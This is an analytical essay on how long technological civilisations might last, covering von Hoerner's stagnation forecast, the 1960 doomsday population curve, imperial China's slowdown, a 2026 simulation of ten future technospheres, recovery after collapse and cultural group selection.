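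The required fall in risk is large. Thorstad (2023), in *Three mistakes in the moral mathematics of existential risk*, warns against discussing total long-run risk without working out what it implies for each period. To have even one chance in a thousand of lasting a million years, a civilisation must keep its average risk below about 0.07% a century, some 240 times lower than one in six. Humans probably lived with a lower extinction risk than that for most of their history, since 1 in 870,000 a year comes to about 0.01% a century. But no society has brought the risk down to that level after inventing the means to destroy itself.

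## Stagnation: von Hoerner's forecast, imperial China and a shrinking population

A society might try to reduce its risk by controlling everything that could prove dangerous. Sebastian von Hoerner, the astrophysicist who calculated the heat limit, suspected that any long-lived civilisation would have done this and stopped developing as a result.

Von Hoerner first wrote about how civilisations end in a 1961 paper in *Science*, in which he tried to estimate how far away the nearest civilisation with radio might be. That distance depends on how long such civilisations last, so he listed four ways they could end and guessed a probability and an average lifetime for each.

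| How the technical civilisation ends | Chance | Average lifetime |
|---|---|---|
| It destroys all life on its planet | 5% | 100 years |
| It destroys only the higher forms of life | 60% | 30 years |
| Its members degenerate physically or mentally | 15% | 30,000 years |
| It loses interest in science and technology | 20% | 10,000 years |

These figures give an average lifetime of about 6,500 years. Self-destruction has a 65% chance but adds only 23 years to the average, and the rest comes from civilisations that degenerate or lose interest. Any civilisation that people on Earth contacted would probably be about 12,000 years old, because civilisations that last longer are easier to find.

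According to TIME's report on the paper, von Hoerner thought that two motives that encourage science, a fight for supremacy and a desire for an easy life, could later lead to war and degeneration. He expected perhaps ten civilisations within 1,000 light-years of Earth.

Von Hoerner guessed these percentages during a tense year of the Cold War. If he had put the chance of self-destruction at 30% and kept everything else in proportion, the average lifetime would have doubled. In *Astronomical Aspects of Interstellar Communication*, von Hoerner (1973) instead used a lifetime of 100,000 years, which he called "just a free guess".

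### Three crises and their price

By the 1970s von Hoerner had a fuller argument. He thought every emerging civilisation would face three crises: population growth, self-destruction and genetic degeneration.

Population grows because medicine lengthens lives before people choose to have fewer children. Emigration into space cannot solve the problem of this growth. In 1972 the Earth would have had to send 200,000 people into space every day to keep its population level. Even if it could travel at nearly the speed of light, a civilisation growing by 2% a year would fill 30,000 planets in about 500 years, and after that it could not spread fast enough to keep up with its growth.

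Self-destruction was a danger because each new generation of weapons, arriving about every seven years, could upset the balance between the nuclear powers. If each change carried a 10% chance of nuclear war, a war within 46 years would be more likely than not. At that rate, the world would have had a 44% chance of avoiding nuclear war from 1972 until now.

Von Hoerner expected genetic degeneration to take thousands of years. Medicine keeps alive people who would once have died before having children, so harmful mutations accumulate. He saw no remedy except selective breeding, and he called the question of who would choose the desirable traits "a terrible thought". This is the least convincing of his three crises, because doctors can treat a hereditary disease in each generation without breeding it out, and a civilisation with thousands of years to prepare might learn to correct the faulty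 genes.

Earlier societies had outside help with such problems. Crowded countries sent emigrants overseas, a common enemy united quarrelling tribes, and when an empire grew old, "healthy young barbarians" took over. A civilisation that fills its planet has no such help, so von Hoerner thought it would need a strong world government. He also held that competition drives development. A world government would have to suppress competition, which had become too dangerous, so development would stop. If the government also bred people to be content, nobody would want to resume development, and the stagnation could be irreversible.

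Von Hoerner called this a possibility, not a prediction, and said he hoped it was wrong. In *FORUM*, a 1979 magazine interview with Gearhart, he suggested that civilisations might either blow themselves up or stagnate, with little in between, but he could not believe that there would be no exceptions among a billion cases. As a way out, he proposed radio contact between civilisations, which would let them compete without being able to kill each other. He calculated that a search would need to last between 2,000 and 6,000 years to have a good chance of an answer, so a civilisation would have to be restless enough to start one and then stay stable long enough to continue it.

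Others have imagined stagnation without a government that enforces it. *Stagnant Supercivilizations and Interstellar Travel* (Nielsen 2017) describes Carl Sagan and William Newman's suggestion that people who had become practically immortal would strictly limit births and avoid dangerous journeys. Those who cared least about living long would die off first, leaving an increasingly cautious population. Nielsen doubts that a very advanced civilisation could stay stagnant for long, because it would keep learning. Even if it never left its own planetary system, it could make other planets habitable and watch life develop on them. This objection is fair against stagnation through boredom, but weaker against von Hoerner's version, in which the government would treat new knowledge as a threat.

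### Infinity on 13 November 2026

Events have now tested the population crisis. Exponential growth means a constant percentage increase each year. In von Hoerner's equation the percentage itself rises in proportion to the population, N, so the growth rate is aN, where a is 5 × 10^−12 per person per year. In 1972, with 3.73 billion people, this gave 1.9% a year, close to the actual 2.0%. The yearly increase in people is the growth rate times the population:

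dN/dt = aN²

The solution is

N = 1/(a(t∞ − t))

where t is the year and t∞ is the date at which the population becomes infinite. The time left is 1/(aN), which in 1972 came to 54 years, so t∞ was 2026. The population doubles each time half of the remaining years have passed, so it would have doubled in 27 years and then again in 13 and a half.

Von Hoerner was following Von Foerster, Mora and Amiot (1960), who in *Doomsday* fitted a slightly more general curve to 24 estimates of world population from the time of Christ to 1958, with a typical error of 7%. On their curve, population became infinite in 2026.87, give or take five and a half years, which they turned into Friday, 13 November 2026. The exact day, Heinz von Foerster's birthday, was a joke, but the trend was real. They calculated that Charlemagne could have predicted the date to within 300 years and Napoleon to within 30.

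Most animal populations grow more slowly as they become crowded. Von Foerster and colleagues proposed that people are different because they can communicate, so a larger population can cooperate better against nature. In 1993 the economist Michael Kremer explained the trend with a loop much like Ester Boserup's, in which a larger population invents more. He pointed out that after rising seas separated the continents about 10,000 years ago, the largest populations had the most advanced technology by 1500. The Old World was the most advanced, followed by the Americas, Australia and Tasmania.

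The table compares von Hoerner's equation with United Nations estimates.

| Year | Population, equation | Population, actual | Yearly growth, equation | Yearly growth, actual |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1990 | 5.6 billion | 5.3 billion | 2.8% | 1.8% |
| 2000 | 7.7 billion | 6.2 billion | 3.8% | 1.4% |
| 2010 | 12.5 billion | 7.0 billion | 6.3% | 1.3% |
| 2020 | 33 billion | 7.9 billion | 17% | 1.0% |
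| 2025 | 200 billion | 8.2 billion | 100% | 0.8% |

On 13 November 2026 about 8.3 billion people were alive. The population growth rate had peaked at a little over 2% in the 1960s, so growth was already starting to depart from the curve when von Hoerner wrote that he saw no sign of this.

Population stopped following the curve because people had fewer children. The world average fell from about five per woman in the 1960s to a little over two today, as fewer children died, more girls went to school, contraception became available, and families moved to cities, where children cost more to raise. Kremer's loop depends on better technology leading to more people, but in the richer societies better technology led to higher incomes and smaller families.

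Von Foerster and colleagues were right that growth would stop if the birth rate fell to about half its 1960 level. They expected this to need a deliberate control mechanism, which they called a "peoplo-stat". Some governments used force, including China's with its one-child policy and India's with its sterilisation campaign of the 1970s. But births fell about as far in Brazil, where the government never tried to limit them. Most of the world has therefore been getting through von Hoerner's first crisis without the regimentation he thought survivors would need.

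### China after the Song dynasty

Testing von Hoerner's other claim, that stability without competition ends development, requires a large, long-lived state. The example historians have argued about most is imperial China.

Under the Song dynasty (960–1279), China probably had the most advanced technology in the world. Printers experimented with movable type four centuries before Gutenberg, sailors used the magnetic compass, armies used gunpowder and the state issued paper money. The historian Robert Hartwell estimated that China produced about 125,000 tonnes of iron in 1078, more than Britain did in the 1780s, though others think he read too much into the tax records. A treatise of 1313 describes a water-powered machine that spun hemp on 32 spindles.

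Chinese farmers adopted maize and sweet potatoes from the Americas, and the population grew from roughly 100 million around 1100 to over 400 million by 1850. But major inventions became rare, and some techniques, including the spinning machine, disappeared. In 2018 Stephen Broadberry, Hanhui Guan and David Daokui Li estimated that output per person stayed fairly high under the Song and the Ming (1368–1644), then declined under the Qing (1644–1912). That fits a long slowdown better than a complete halt.

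The explanation closest to von Hoerner's is that China was a single state without serious rivals. The Ming court sent out seven voyages between 1405 and 1433, reaching as far as East Africa, and when it ended them no other Chinese ruler could take over the project. Columbus, by contrast, could turn to Spain after failing to persuade the king of Portugal. The Song evidence also supports this explanation, because the Song shared China with hostile states to the north and spent heavily on defence against them. Walter Scheidel's *Escape from Rome* (2019) similarly credits modern growth partly to the fact that nobody managed to rebuild the Roman Empire in Europe.

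The rivalry also did great damage. Invaders from the north took the Song capital, Kaifeng, in 1127 and carried off its water-driven astronomical clock, which the Song never managed to replace. The Mongols conquered the rest of the country by 1279. Some of the slowdown may therefore be due to war rather than stability.

The historian Donald Cardwell made a broader version of the argument in 1972, when he observed that no nation stays highly inventive for more than a historically short period. The economic historian Joel Mokyr named this Cardwell's law. He argues that success creates groups whose skills and wealth depend on existing methods, and that these groups use politics to block new ones. In a continent of many states, invention can then move to a neighbour, as it did when leadership passed from Italy to the Netherlands and then to Britain, but in a single empire it has nowhere else to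 go. Mokyr also thinks that the Chinese state had promoted many inventions, so progress slowed when officials lost interest and private inventors did not replace them. The evidence for the law comes from only a few countries, however, and the United States has now led in many technologies for about a century.

Other historians explain the slowdown through costs. In *The Pattern of the Chinese Past* (1973), Mark Elvin argued that China's large population made labour cheap and materials expensive, so it made sense for merchants to save cloth and fuel rather than workers' time. Farming was already so productive that only modern inputs could improve it much, and the growing population consumed any surplus. Robert Allen showed how much wages could matter by calculating the return on buying a spinning jenny, an early British machine. It would have earned about 38% a year in England and 2.5% in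 France, and lost money in India. Costs explain why few people would have bought a labour-saving machine, but they explain less well why invention slowed in other fields, such as astronomy or medicine.

Kenneth Pomeranz, in *The Great Divergence* (2000), emphasises coal. The Yangtze delta, the richest part of China, lay about 1,000 km from the main deposits in the north-west. Those mines were dry and needed ventilation, whereas British mines flooded, which gave people a reason to build steam engines to pump out the water. Coal can explain why Britain industrialised first, but not why China slowed down, because the slowdown began centuries earlier and Song ironworkers had already used coal on a large scale.

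The evidence gives von Hoerner some support, because a unified state can end a whole line of development with one decision and may face little pressure to reverse it. The evidence that stagnation would be irreversible is much weaker, since China industrialised within a few decades in the late twentieth century. However, it did so with foreign technology and under pressure from richer rivals. A stagnant world state would have neither, and no historical case shows whether it could recover.

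### Too few people to invent

Von Hoerner feared that too many people would lead to stagnation, but the fall in births has raised the possibility that too few people could do so. More than half of all countries now have fewer births than they need to replace their populations. The United Nations projected in 2024 that the world population would peak at about 10.3 billion in the 2080s and then begin to fall.

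In *The End of Economic Growth?* (2022), the economist Charles Jones asks what happens if the decline continues. His starting point is the same as Kremer's: people produce new ideas, so fewer people produce fewer of them. Suppose that technology improves by g a year at first, that this rate is proportional to the number of researchers, and that their number shrinks by η a year. The growth rate then shrinks by η a year too. All the future growth adds up to g/η, so technology ends at

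exp(g/η)

times its starting level. If g is 1% and η is 0.5%, then g/η is 2 and technology ends about 7.4 times higher than it began. It never quite stops improving, but it never passes that level either.

The result is worse if new ideas get harder to find. In 2020 Nicholas Bloom, Jones and two colleagues found that doubling the density of computer chips took 18 times as many researchers as it had in the early 1970s. Their estimate for the whole American economy implies that each time technology doubles, the same percentage improvement takes about eight times as much research. With the same g and η, technology then ends at only 1.9 times its starting level.

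| Years from the start | Researchers remaining | Technology, if ideas stay as easy to find | Technology, if ideas get harder to find |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 61% | 2.2 times | 1.5 times |
| 500 | 8% | 6.3 times | 1.9 times |
| 1,000 | 0.7% | 7.3 times | 1.9 times |
| Limit | None | 7.4 times | 1.9 times |

Jones calls this outcome the "Empty Planet", after a 2019 book by Darrell Bricker and John Ibbitson. Living standards level off while the population dwindles. Even if governments can encourage births, waiting too long may leave them with no policy better than one that leads to the same outcome. This stagnation would be irreversible, but it would not involve the regimentation that von Hoerner described.

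Several things could delay or prevent this. The number of researchers depends on the share of people who do research as well as on the total population. In 2018 the world had about nine million full-time researchers, a little over 0.1% of its people. Raising that to 1% would offset a population decline of 0.5% a year for some 400 years. Birth rates may also recover, and the economist Robin Hanson expects groups that keep having many children to replace those that don't. Population size is also not the only factor, since for several centuries after the Song, China had the world's largest population but was not the most inventive society.

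### Machines as researchers

If machines can do research, the supply of new ideas might no longer depend on population. Jones accepts that artificial intelligence might raise research output enough for living standards to keep growing while the population falls. His earlier work with Philippe Aghion and Benjamin Jones showed that growth could accelerate if machines did all the work of invention, but would stay limited if some essential tasks remained hard to automate.

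Suppose people and machines each contribute half of the research effort, so that a 1% increase in either raises the total by 0.5%. If the number of human researchers falls by 0.5% a year, machine research needs to grow by only 0.5% a year to keep the total constant. Constant effort is enough for steady growth if ideas stay as easy to find. If ideas get harder to find at the rate that Bloom and his colleagues estimated, growth of 1% a year would need about 3% more research effort each year, so machine research would have to grow by about 6.5% a year. Machine research could easily grow that fast for decades, but sustaining the rate for millennia would be hard because machines need energy.

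If machines cannot replace people in some necessary task, such as running a clinical trial, the number of people still sets the limit. The disagreement resembles the older one over whether capital can replace scarce resources. AI systems already produce original mathematical proofs and write much of the software their developers use, so they have begun to replace people in some tasks. But mathematics and programming are unusually favourable fields because a computer can often check the answer quickly and without a laboratory.

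### A modest plateau everywhere

A civilisation with plenty of researchers might still stop advancing if little were left to discover. Corbet (2025), in *A Less Terrifying Universe?*, suggests that technology everywhere reaches a plateau somewhat above the Earth's present level. In this scenario, other civilisations may be well ahead of ours, but none has made another leap as large as the use of electricity, and none can or wants to rebuild its planetary system to capture its star's energy. This would explain why astronomers see no sign of them. If civilisations typically last much longer than the few centuries for which humans have had advanced technology, nearly all of them will have reached the plateau.

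Corbet's evidence for a slowdown on Earth is thin. He cites a 2023 study by Michael Park and colleagues, which found that scientific papers and patents had become less likely to displace earlier work, but Vincent Holst and colleagues have since attributed much of that decline to gaps in the data. He also notes that computer chips are improving more slowly and that energy use per person in the United States has fallen since 1979. These trends show that particular technologies mature and that rich people can stop wanting more energy, but not that there are no new fields left to develop. His better argument is that physics sets some limit, which would be the same for every species. He offers no way to tell how high that limit is, and present technology could be far below it.

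Corbet's civilisations need a reason not to explore the Galaxy, since even modest technology might be enough to build self-copying probes, but they don't need a tyranny to hold them back as von Hoerner's survivors do. Corbet proposes that they would lose interest after meeting perhaps 100 others much like themselves, and would fear losing control of their probes. If the Galaxy holds about 100,000 civilisations, each would then explore around 0.1% of it. He says this explanation may be the weakest link in his argument. It faces the same difficulty von Hoerner admitted in 1979, because a single civilisation that did not get bored or frightened could send its probes everywhere.

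## Ten simulated futures over a thousand years

Von Hoerner's world government and Corbet's plateau would each leave a civilisation in one state permanently. Past societies often fell and rose again, and a technological civilisation might do the same. Celia Blanco, of Spain's Centre for Astrobiology, simulated this possibility with Jacob Haqq-Misra and George Profitiliotis in *Projections of Earth's Technosphere* (April 2026). Their main measure is the duty cycle, the share of a civilisation's lifespan during which it is technologically active. A civilisation that lasts 1,000 years with a duty cycle of 40% is active for 400 years and dormant for 600.

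### Where the ten futures come from

The futures come from an earlier paper with the same main title, the 2025 *Projections of Earth's Technosphere*. Its authors, Haqq-Misra, Profitiliotis and Ravi Kopparapu, wanted examples of technology that astronomers might look for on other planets. They described a future society by its economy (scarcity or plenty), its politics (rule by one, few, all or none) and its structure (hierarchical or not), which gives 16 combinations. Five further choices, such as whether anyone plans the technology and how far it spreads beyond Earth, can be combined in 360 ways, so there are 16 × 360 = 5,760 possible futures.

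Most of these combinations are inconsistent. Rule by one person, for example, doesn't fit a society without a hierarchy. The researchers scored each pair of choices for consistency, using the language model Claude to draft arguments for and against. Claude made some mistakes, and the researchers made the final decisions. They discarded the inconsistent combinations, merged similar ones, and wrote a story for each of the ten futures that remained.

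This method cannot show how likely any of the ten futures is. Haqq Misra (2026) says in *Blue Marble Space in 1000 Years* that the group does not rank them and does not expect the real future to match any of them exactly. All ten assume that humans have not gone extinct.

### How the simulation runs

Each simulated civilisation starts with a technology level of 1 and a stock of resources. In every active year, its technology rises by a fixed amount and it uses a fixed amount of the stock. It collapses when the stock runs out or a disaster strikes. The chance of a disaster each year, called the hazard, is fixed. A collapse destroys part of the civilisation's technology and any remaining stock. The civilisation then lies dormant for a set number of years, after which the stock refills to a set fraction of its original size and growth resumes.

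Five of the futures have a hazard of zero, so anyone can work them out by hand. In one of them, "Ouroboros", a world of oligarchs repeatedly grows and collapses. It starts with a stock of 800 units, uses 1.3 a year, lies dormant for 70 years after each collapse and gets back 35% of the original stock.

- The first stock lasts 800/1.3 = 615 years.
- Dormancy lasts until year 685. The refill of 280 units then lasts 215 years, so the second collapse comes around year 900.
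- Dormancy lasts until about year 971, which leaves 29 active years before the simulation ends.

That makes about 860 active years, a duty cycle of 86%.

The civilisation in "Living with the Land" starts with 600 units and uses 2.5 a year, so it collapses in year 240. After each collapse it lies dormant for 100 years and recovers only 10% of its starting stock. Each refill of 60 units lasts 24 years, and the civilisation has six such spells before the simulation ends. It is active for 240 + 6 × 24 = 384 years, or 38% of the time.

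A high duty cycle doesn't mean that a civilisation is advancing, because a civilisation counts as active whenever it has resources left, however little technology it has. Living with the Land reaches 2.4 times its starting technology before the first collapse, but keeps only a fifth of its technology each time it falls. After the third collapse it never regains a fifth of its starting level, so some of its "active" years would hardly count as technological. Ouroboros keeps 60% each time and ends the thousand years at 0.93 times its starting level.

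### What happened in the simulations

Blanco and colleagues ran each future 200 times, varying the starting stock and yearly use by about 5% and the dormant period by about ten years. Seven futures collapsed in every run, and two never did. The table compares these results with a simple calculation that uses only the size of the stock, the rate of use and the hazard.

| Future | What it describes | First stock lasts | Hazard per year | Calculated chance of no collapse | Runs without collapse |
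|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Big Brother is Watching | An autocrat rations scarce resources | 333 years | 0.3% | 0 | 0 |
| Wild West | Rivals compete for scarce resources | 467 years | 0.1% | 0 | 0 |
| Golden Age | Plenty for all, with power widely shared | For ever | 0 | 100% | 100% |
| Living with the Land | Subsistence with simple tools | 240 years | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Transhumanism | Plenty, with Earth and Mars re-engineered | 25,000 years | 0.05% | 61% | About 66% |
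| Sword of Damocles | Everyone depends on fragile technology | 1,600 years | 0.5% | 0.7% | 0 |
| Restoration | Simple technology heals the Earth after a collapse | 267 years | 0.1% | 0 | 0 |
| Ouroboros | Oligarchs extract what they can between collapses | 615 years | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Deus Ex Machina | Sentient machines expand into space | 692 years | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Out of Eden | People restore the Earth while technology moves into space | For ever | 0 | 100% | 100% |

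The simple calculation explains nearly all of the variation in which futures collapse. In six futures the resource stock cannot last 1,000 years, so collapse is certain. Sword of Damocles has enough resources, but a random disaster should strike about 149 runs in 150. Transhumanism was the only future whose outcome varied from run to run.

The simulations also show what happens after the first collapse. Deus Ex Machina and Living with the Land both collapsed in every run, but Deus Ex Machina was active 91% of the time and Living with the Land 38%. Restoration collapsed about seven and a half times per run on average and was active 57% of the time. Big Brother is Watching collapsed nearly ten times. Some of these counts depend on where the simulation stops. A hand calculation puts Deus Ex Machina's second collapse at about year 1,004, just after the 1,000-year cutoff, so small variations decide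 whether a run records one collapse or two, and the average is about 1.5.

### Which settings matter most

Blanco and colleagues then changed one setting at a time in the seven futures that always collapsed. They varied yearly use from 0.1 to 2.5 units, the refill from 10% to 80%, the dormant period from 5 to 100 years and the hazard from zero to 0.5%. They report that yearly use and the refill made the most difference, except in Sword of Damocles, where the hazard did. The share of technology that survives a collapse made almost no difference. They conclude that using fewer resources may matter at least as much as preventing disasters.

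Lower use has an obvious advantage, because it is the only one of these changes that can delay the first collapse when resources are the problem. The case for ranking the refill above the dormant period is weaker. After the first collapse, if no random disaster intervenes, the share of time a civilisation is active settles at

s/(s + d)

where s is the number of years a refill lasts and d is the number of dormant years. Halving the dormant period therefore does as much good as doubling the refill or halving yearly use. In Living with the Land, raising the refill from 10% to 80% lifts the duty cycle from 38% to 70%, but cutting the dormant period from 100 years to 5 lifts it to about 87%. By the published equations, rebuilding quickly deserves at least as much attention as saving a large stock.

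The same formula shows how much a duty cycle can depend on the length of the simulation. Living with the Land gets most of its active time from its large first stock. Over many thousands of years, its duty cycle would fall from 38% towards 24/124, or 19%, and that of Ouroboros from 86% towards 75%.

Blanco and colleagues also found thresholds near which a small change has a large effect. Some of these result from the cut-off too. Ouroboros avoids collapse if its yearly use falls just below 0.8 units, but only because the simulation ends at year 1,000. At 0.79 units, the stock would run out in year 1,013.

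### Luck or design

Blanco and colleagues conclude that the long-term fate of a civilisation appears to be "less a matter of luck than of design". However, the yearly background hazard varies between the futures from zero to 0.5%, and it is zero in the two that never collapse. Universe Today's *Which Types of Civilizations Collapse and Which Can Endure?* repeats the conclusion and wrongly states that background hazards are the same for every future.

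Golden Age and Out of Eden also use no resources. They last because Blanco and colleagues gave them nothing that could end them. If Golden Age had Wild West's 0.1% annual hazard, it would have a 37% chance of getting through the thousand years without a collapse. Even so, a collapse would do no harm, because its settings include a dormant period of zero and a complete refill.

These settings are hard to reconcile with the original story. Haqq-Misra, Profitiliotis and Kopparapu estimated that Golden Age would use about a third more energy than the world does now, cause 3.4 times as much industrial pollution and have 750 parts per million of carbon dioxide in its air, compared with about 420 today. It would be surprising if such a world faced no environmental risk. Living with the Land uses the least energy of the ten in the original story, about a twentieth of what the world uses today, yet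 the simulation gives it the highest rate of resource use. A high rate would make sense for the centuries before its people gave up advanced technology, but the simulation keeps it for the whole thousand years.

The evidence that good government prevents collapse is no stronger. Blanco and colleagues assumed that a dictatorship recovers fairly quickly but gets little of its stock back, that oligarchies tend to fall further and recover more slowly, and that shared power allows the widest range of outcomes. They cite Tainter on the fragility of complex, centralised systems and Elinor Ostrom on the resilience of overlapping authorities, but they say their numbers are not based on observation. Five of the ten futures have shared power. Of these, two never collapse, one usually doesn't, and two always do. The difference comes mainly from how fast each uses its resources, which they set separately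 from the form of government.

Technology has no effect on either danger. It doesn't make mining more efficient, open up new resources, deflect asteroids or produce new weapons. The share of technology that survives a collapse therefore hardly affects the results, and the simulation cannot address the main question about technological civilisations, which is whether their growing power makes them safer. Blanco and colleagues acknowledge part of this, noting that fusion or asteroid mining would enlarge the stock and that steady linear growth is a major simplification. In the original Deus Ex Machina story, for example, energy use grows more than 10,000-fold, but in the simulation the civilisation's technology never even doubles.

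Luck still matters where the settings allow it. In Transhumanism, nearly identical civilisations met different fates purely because of the random draws.

The model shows that two civilisations can both be certain to collapse and still differ greatly in how much of their history they spend active. Much of that difference comes from the length of their dormant periods. This matters to astronomers because a civilisation that is usually dormant would usually be silent. The model also shows that a civilisation living on a finite stock will eventually collapse at any rate of use above zero. The stock refills only after a collapse, so the model can represent a renewable flow only by setting use to zero.

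### Seeds and manuals

Every simulated civilisation also recovers from every collapse, because the refill always comes on schedule. A real one might not. Vartan (2026), in *A 1,000-Year Simulation Reveals What Could Save Civilization From Collapse*, draws the practical lesson that people should use fewer resources, preserve knowledge and make rebuilding easier. Some organisations are already trying to do the last two.

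The best-known store is the Svalbard Global Seed Vault, on a Norwegian island in the Arctic, which holds more than a million seed samples from nearly every country. It has worked once on a small scale. In 2015, scientists who had lost access to their seed bank near Aleppo during the Syrian war withdrew their duplicates, grew them and later sent fresh seed back. But they had aircraft, laboratories and colleagues in other countries. Survivors of a global collapse would have to know about the vault and reach it while some of the seeds were still alive. Blanco and colleagues also mention a store of frozen cells from threatened species, which Colossal Biosciences has set up in Dubai. It seems much less useful for recovery, since the cells need constant cooling and turning them into animals takes an advanced laboratory.

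Knowledge is harder to store than seeds because much of it is skill. The designer Thomas Thwaites tried to build a toaster from raw materials, smelting the ore and making the plastic himself, and it worked for thirty seconds. The Long Now Foundation, an American organisation that promotes long-term thinking, tells this story in *How hard would it be to restart civilization from scratch* to show how many other technologies each technology depends on. The foundation is assembling a library called the Manual for Civilization. The foundation's director, Alexander Rose, has pointed out that aqueducts are worthless without a society to maintain them.

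A library also helps only if people can read it. Blanco and colleagues suggest learning from researchers who design warnings for nuclear waste sites, which must still make sense thousands of years later. One approach is to pass on the knowledge through teaching, and another is to build markers that people can understand without it. Either could shorten the dormant period, so this work is more valuable than its small budget might suggest.

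### How long recovery might take

In *How long until recovery after collapse*, Jehn uses history to make rough estimates of recovery times. A study of radiocarbon dates from 16 regions or periods, covering 30,000 years, found that most falls in population took between 100 and 500 years to reverse. Populations that had suffered more frequent setbacks recovered faster, so a civilisation that has had few may recover more slowly. Jehn estimates that it takes about 2,000 years to move from foraging to established farming, 2,500 from early farming to a complex pre-industrial society, and 500 from there to a modern economy. The whole path takes around 5,000 years, with a range of 3,400 to 8,500.

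These times are not directly comparable with the simulation's much shorter dormant periods, none of which exceeds 100 years on average. Jehn estimates how long it takes to reach a given level, while a dormant period covers only the years without any activity. After its first collapse, Ouroboros would need about 510 active years, on top of the 70 dormant ones, to regain its former technology. It never does, because the refill lasts only 215 years.

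Jehn's figures could be too high, because survivors would inherit crops, books and the knowledge that engines are possible, none of which the first farmers had. Jehn also suggests that many inventions, such as the wheelbarrow in Europe, came late only because nobody had thought of them. But the figures could be too low, since they come from places that did develop, under a stable climate, and industry arguably began only once, in Britain. China cut the share of its workers in farming from about 80% to 25% in some fifty years, but it used foreign technology, which survivors of a global collapse could not borrow.

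### Industry without easy coal

Britain also had coal close to the surface. A society trying to industrialise again might not, because, as Jehn notes, people have already used up much of the coal and metal that is easy to reach. The astrobiologist Lewis Dartnell, who wrote *The Knowledge* (2014), a guide to rebuilding after a catastrophe, asked whether an industrial society could arise without fossil fuels. His answer was "maybe – but it would be extremely difficult".

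The main problem is heat. Survivors could generate electricity from rivers and wind, but smelting metal and making glass, cement and fertiliser all take high temperatures, which today come mostly from fossil fuels. Wood could supply the heat instead. Lall (2015), in *Re-making a post-apocalyptic world sans fossil fuels?*, points to Brazil, which makes iron in furnaces that burn charcoal. This shows that industry can make iron without coal, but growing the wood takes a lot of land. A modern charcoal furnace needs very roughly 2.5 tonnes of dry wood for each tonne of iron, and a good plantation might grow 10 tonnes of wood per hectare each year. At those rates, replacing the coal behind the world's output of about 1.3 billion tonnes would take about 325 million hectares, roughly the area of India. A society a hundredth as large could easily grow enough wood, which is why Dartnell thinks the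 population would have to be small.

Metal would be a smaller problem for survivors than coal. Coal can be burned only once, but most of the iron ever mined still exists, much of it in buildings and machines that survivors could melt down. Steel left in the open would mostly rust away within several thousand years, so survivors who rebuilt sooner would have more of it to reuse. Some coal remains close to the surface in a few places, such as Wyoming, so a collapse this century would leave survivors more coal than one in 2200.

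Repeated collapses would be harder to recover from than in the simulation, where every refill is the same fraction of the original stock and the tenth recovery is as well supplied as the first. For fossil fuels, it would make more sense for each refill to be a fraction of the one before. Ouroboros would then get 800 units, then 280, then 98, and so on, for a total of about 1,230. At 1.3 units a year, that would support about 950 active years, however long the civilisation waited between active periods.

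## Selection among societies on Earth and among planets

The ten simulated futures ran separately, so no civilisation in them could outlast or replace another. Where many societies coexist, those better at lasting may become the majority without anyone planning it. Some researchers think a process like this made human societies large, and others think it determines which civilisations remain in the Galaxy.

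### What selection needs

Natural selection requires that the members of a population differ, that they pass some of their differences on to successors, and that those differences affect how long members last or how many successors they leave. Zhang and Mace (2021) apply the same requirements to human cultures in *Cultural extinction in evolutionary perspective*.

Under selection by survival, a population changes because some members last longer than others, even if none leaves successors. Suppose there are 1,000 civilisations on separate planets, and none ever settles a new one. Ten are careful, each with a one-in-a-million chance of ending in any year, and the other 990 are risky, each with a one-in-a-thousand chance.

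| Years elapsed | Careful civilisations left | Risky civilisations left | Careful share |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 10 | 990 | 1% |
| 1,000 | 10 | 364 | 3% |
| 4,600 | 10 | 10 | 50% |
| 10,000 | 10 | 0.04 | 99.5% |

After 10,000 years, about ten careful civilisations remain, and there is a 4% chance that any risky ones survive. The group's average hazard has fallen about 180-fold, although no individual civilisation has become safer. If all 1,000 had been risky, probably none would be left.

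Selection with reproduction can produce the opposite result. Suppose one risky civilisation settles other planets, founding two daughter civilisations every thousand years on average, and each daughter has the same hazard and founding rate as its parent. The expected number of civilisations in this family grows at the founding rate minus the hazard, or 0.002 − 0.001 = 0.001 a year. After 10,000 years it is e^10, or about 22,000. The risky kind then outnumbers the careful kind by more than 2,000 to one, even though each risky civilisation is a thousand times more likely to end in a given year.

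That average includes the roughly half of such families that die out, mostly early on. The other half have about 44,000 members on average. A family can last only if each civilisation founds more than one daughter, on average, before it ends. Here each founds an average of two. At one daughter every 2,000 years, each would found an average of only 0.5, and the family would be certain to die out.

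### How long selection took in New Guinea

In *Can group-functional behaviors evolve by cultural group selection?* (1995), Joseph Soltis, Robert Boyd and Peter Richerson tried to measure selection among human groups. They used anthropologists' records from New Guinea, where neighbouring clans often fought. Turchin, in *The New Guinea Puzzle*, reports that 18% of the clans of one people, the Mae Enga, ended in each 25-year generation. Across New Guinea's ethnic groups, the rate ranged from 1.6% to 31.3%, with a median of 16.7%. The median implies about a 0.7% chance of ending each year and a mean lifetime of about 140 years.

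A clan typically ended when it lost a war and its people went to live with relatives in other clans. Most of them survived, so the end of a clan was more like the end of a state than the extinction of a species.

Soltis and colleagues estimated that a custom that helped the group would need 500 to 1,000 years to spread to most clans at these rates. A simple calculation gives a similar answer. It assumes that one clan in 100 starts with the custom, that the custom protects a clan completely, and that surviving clans split to replace the lost ones. At the median rate, 90% of clans would have the custom after about 930 years. If the custom only halved the risk, this would take about 1,800 years.

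Selection of this kind is therefore far too slow to explain customs that spread within a few decades. Groups also change by copying successful neighbours, and people move to groups that are doing well. *Cultural group selection and human cooperation* (2020), a review, separates these two processes from natural selection on groups, because a custom can spread by copying or migration without differences in births or deaths.

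Whether neighbours can copy a custom depends partly on whether they can see it. *Evidence of cultural group selection in territorial lobstering in Maine* gives the example of fishing groups that use radios. Other groups can see the aerials and buy radios themselves. But they can't see a good bookkeeping system, so it might spread only because groups without one fail.

### Can a group inherit anything?

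The philosopher Kim Sterelny doubts that culture has the clear lines of descent that natural selection needs. According to *Major transitions in sociocultural evolution* (2025), his objection is that people rarely copy one model faithfully. They learn from parents, neighbours, friends and their own experience, so a custom has no single ancestor.

This is a serious objection to treating customs as genes, but it matters less for whole groups. A group can keep a rule for centuries even if each member learned it from a dozen people, provided newcomers learn it and others punish them for breaking it. Languages, for instance, descend from earlier ones closely enough for linguists to draw family trees, though nobody learns to speak from one person.

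Researchers can also measure how much of the variation in a custom lies between groups, using a statistic called F_ST. *Applying a cultural multilevel selection framework* calculates it for 44 farming practices among Californian wine growers in three regions. If growers within each region all do the same thing but the regions differ, F_ST is 1. If every region has the same mixture of practices, F_ST is 0, and there are no differences between regions for selection to act on.

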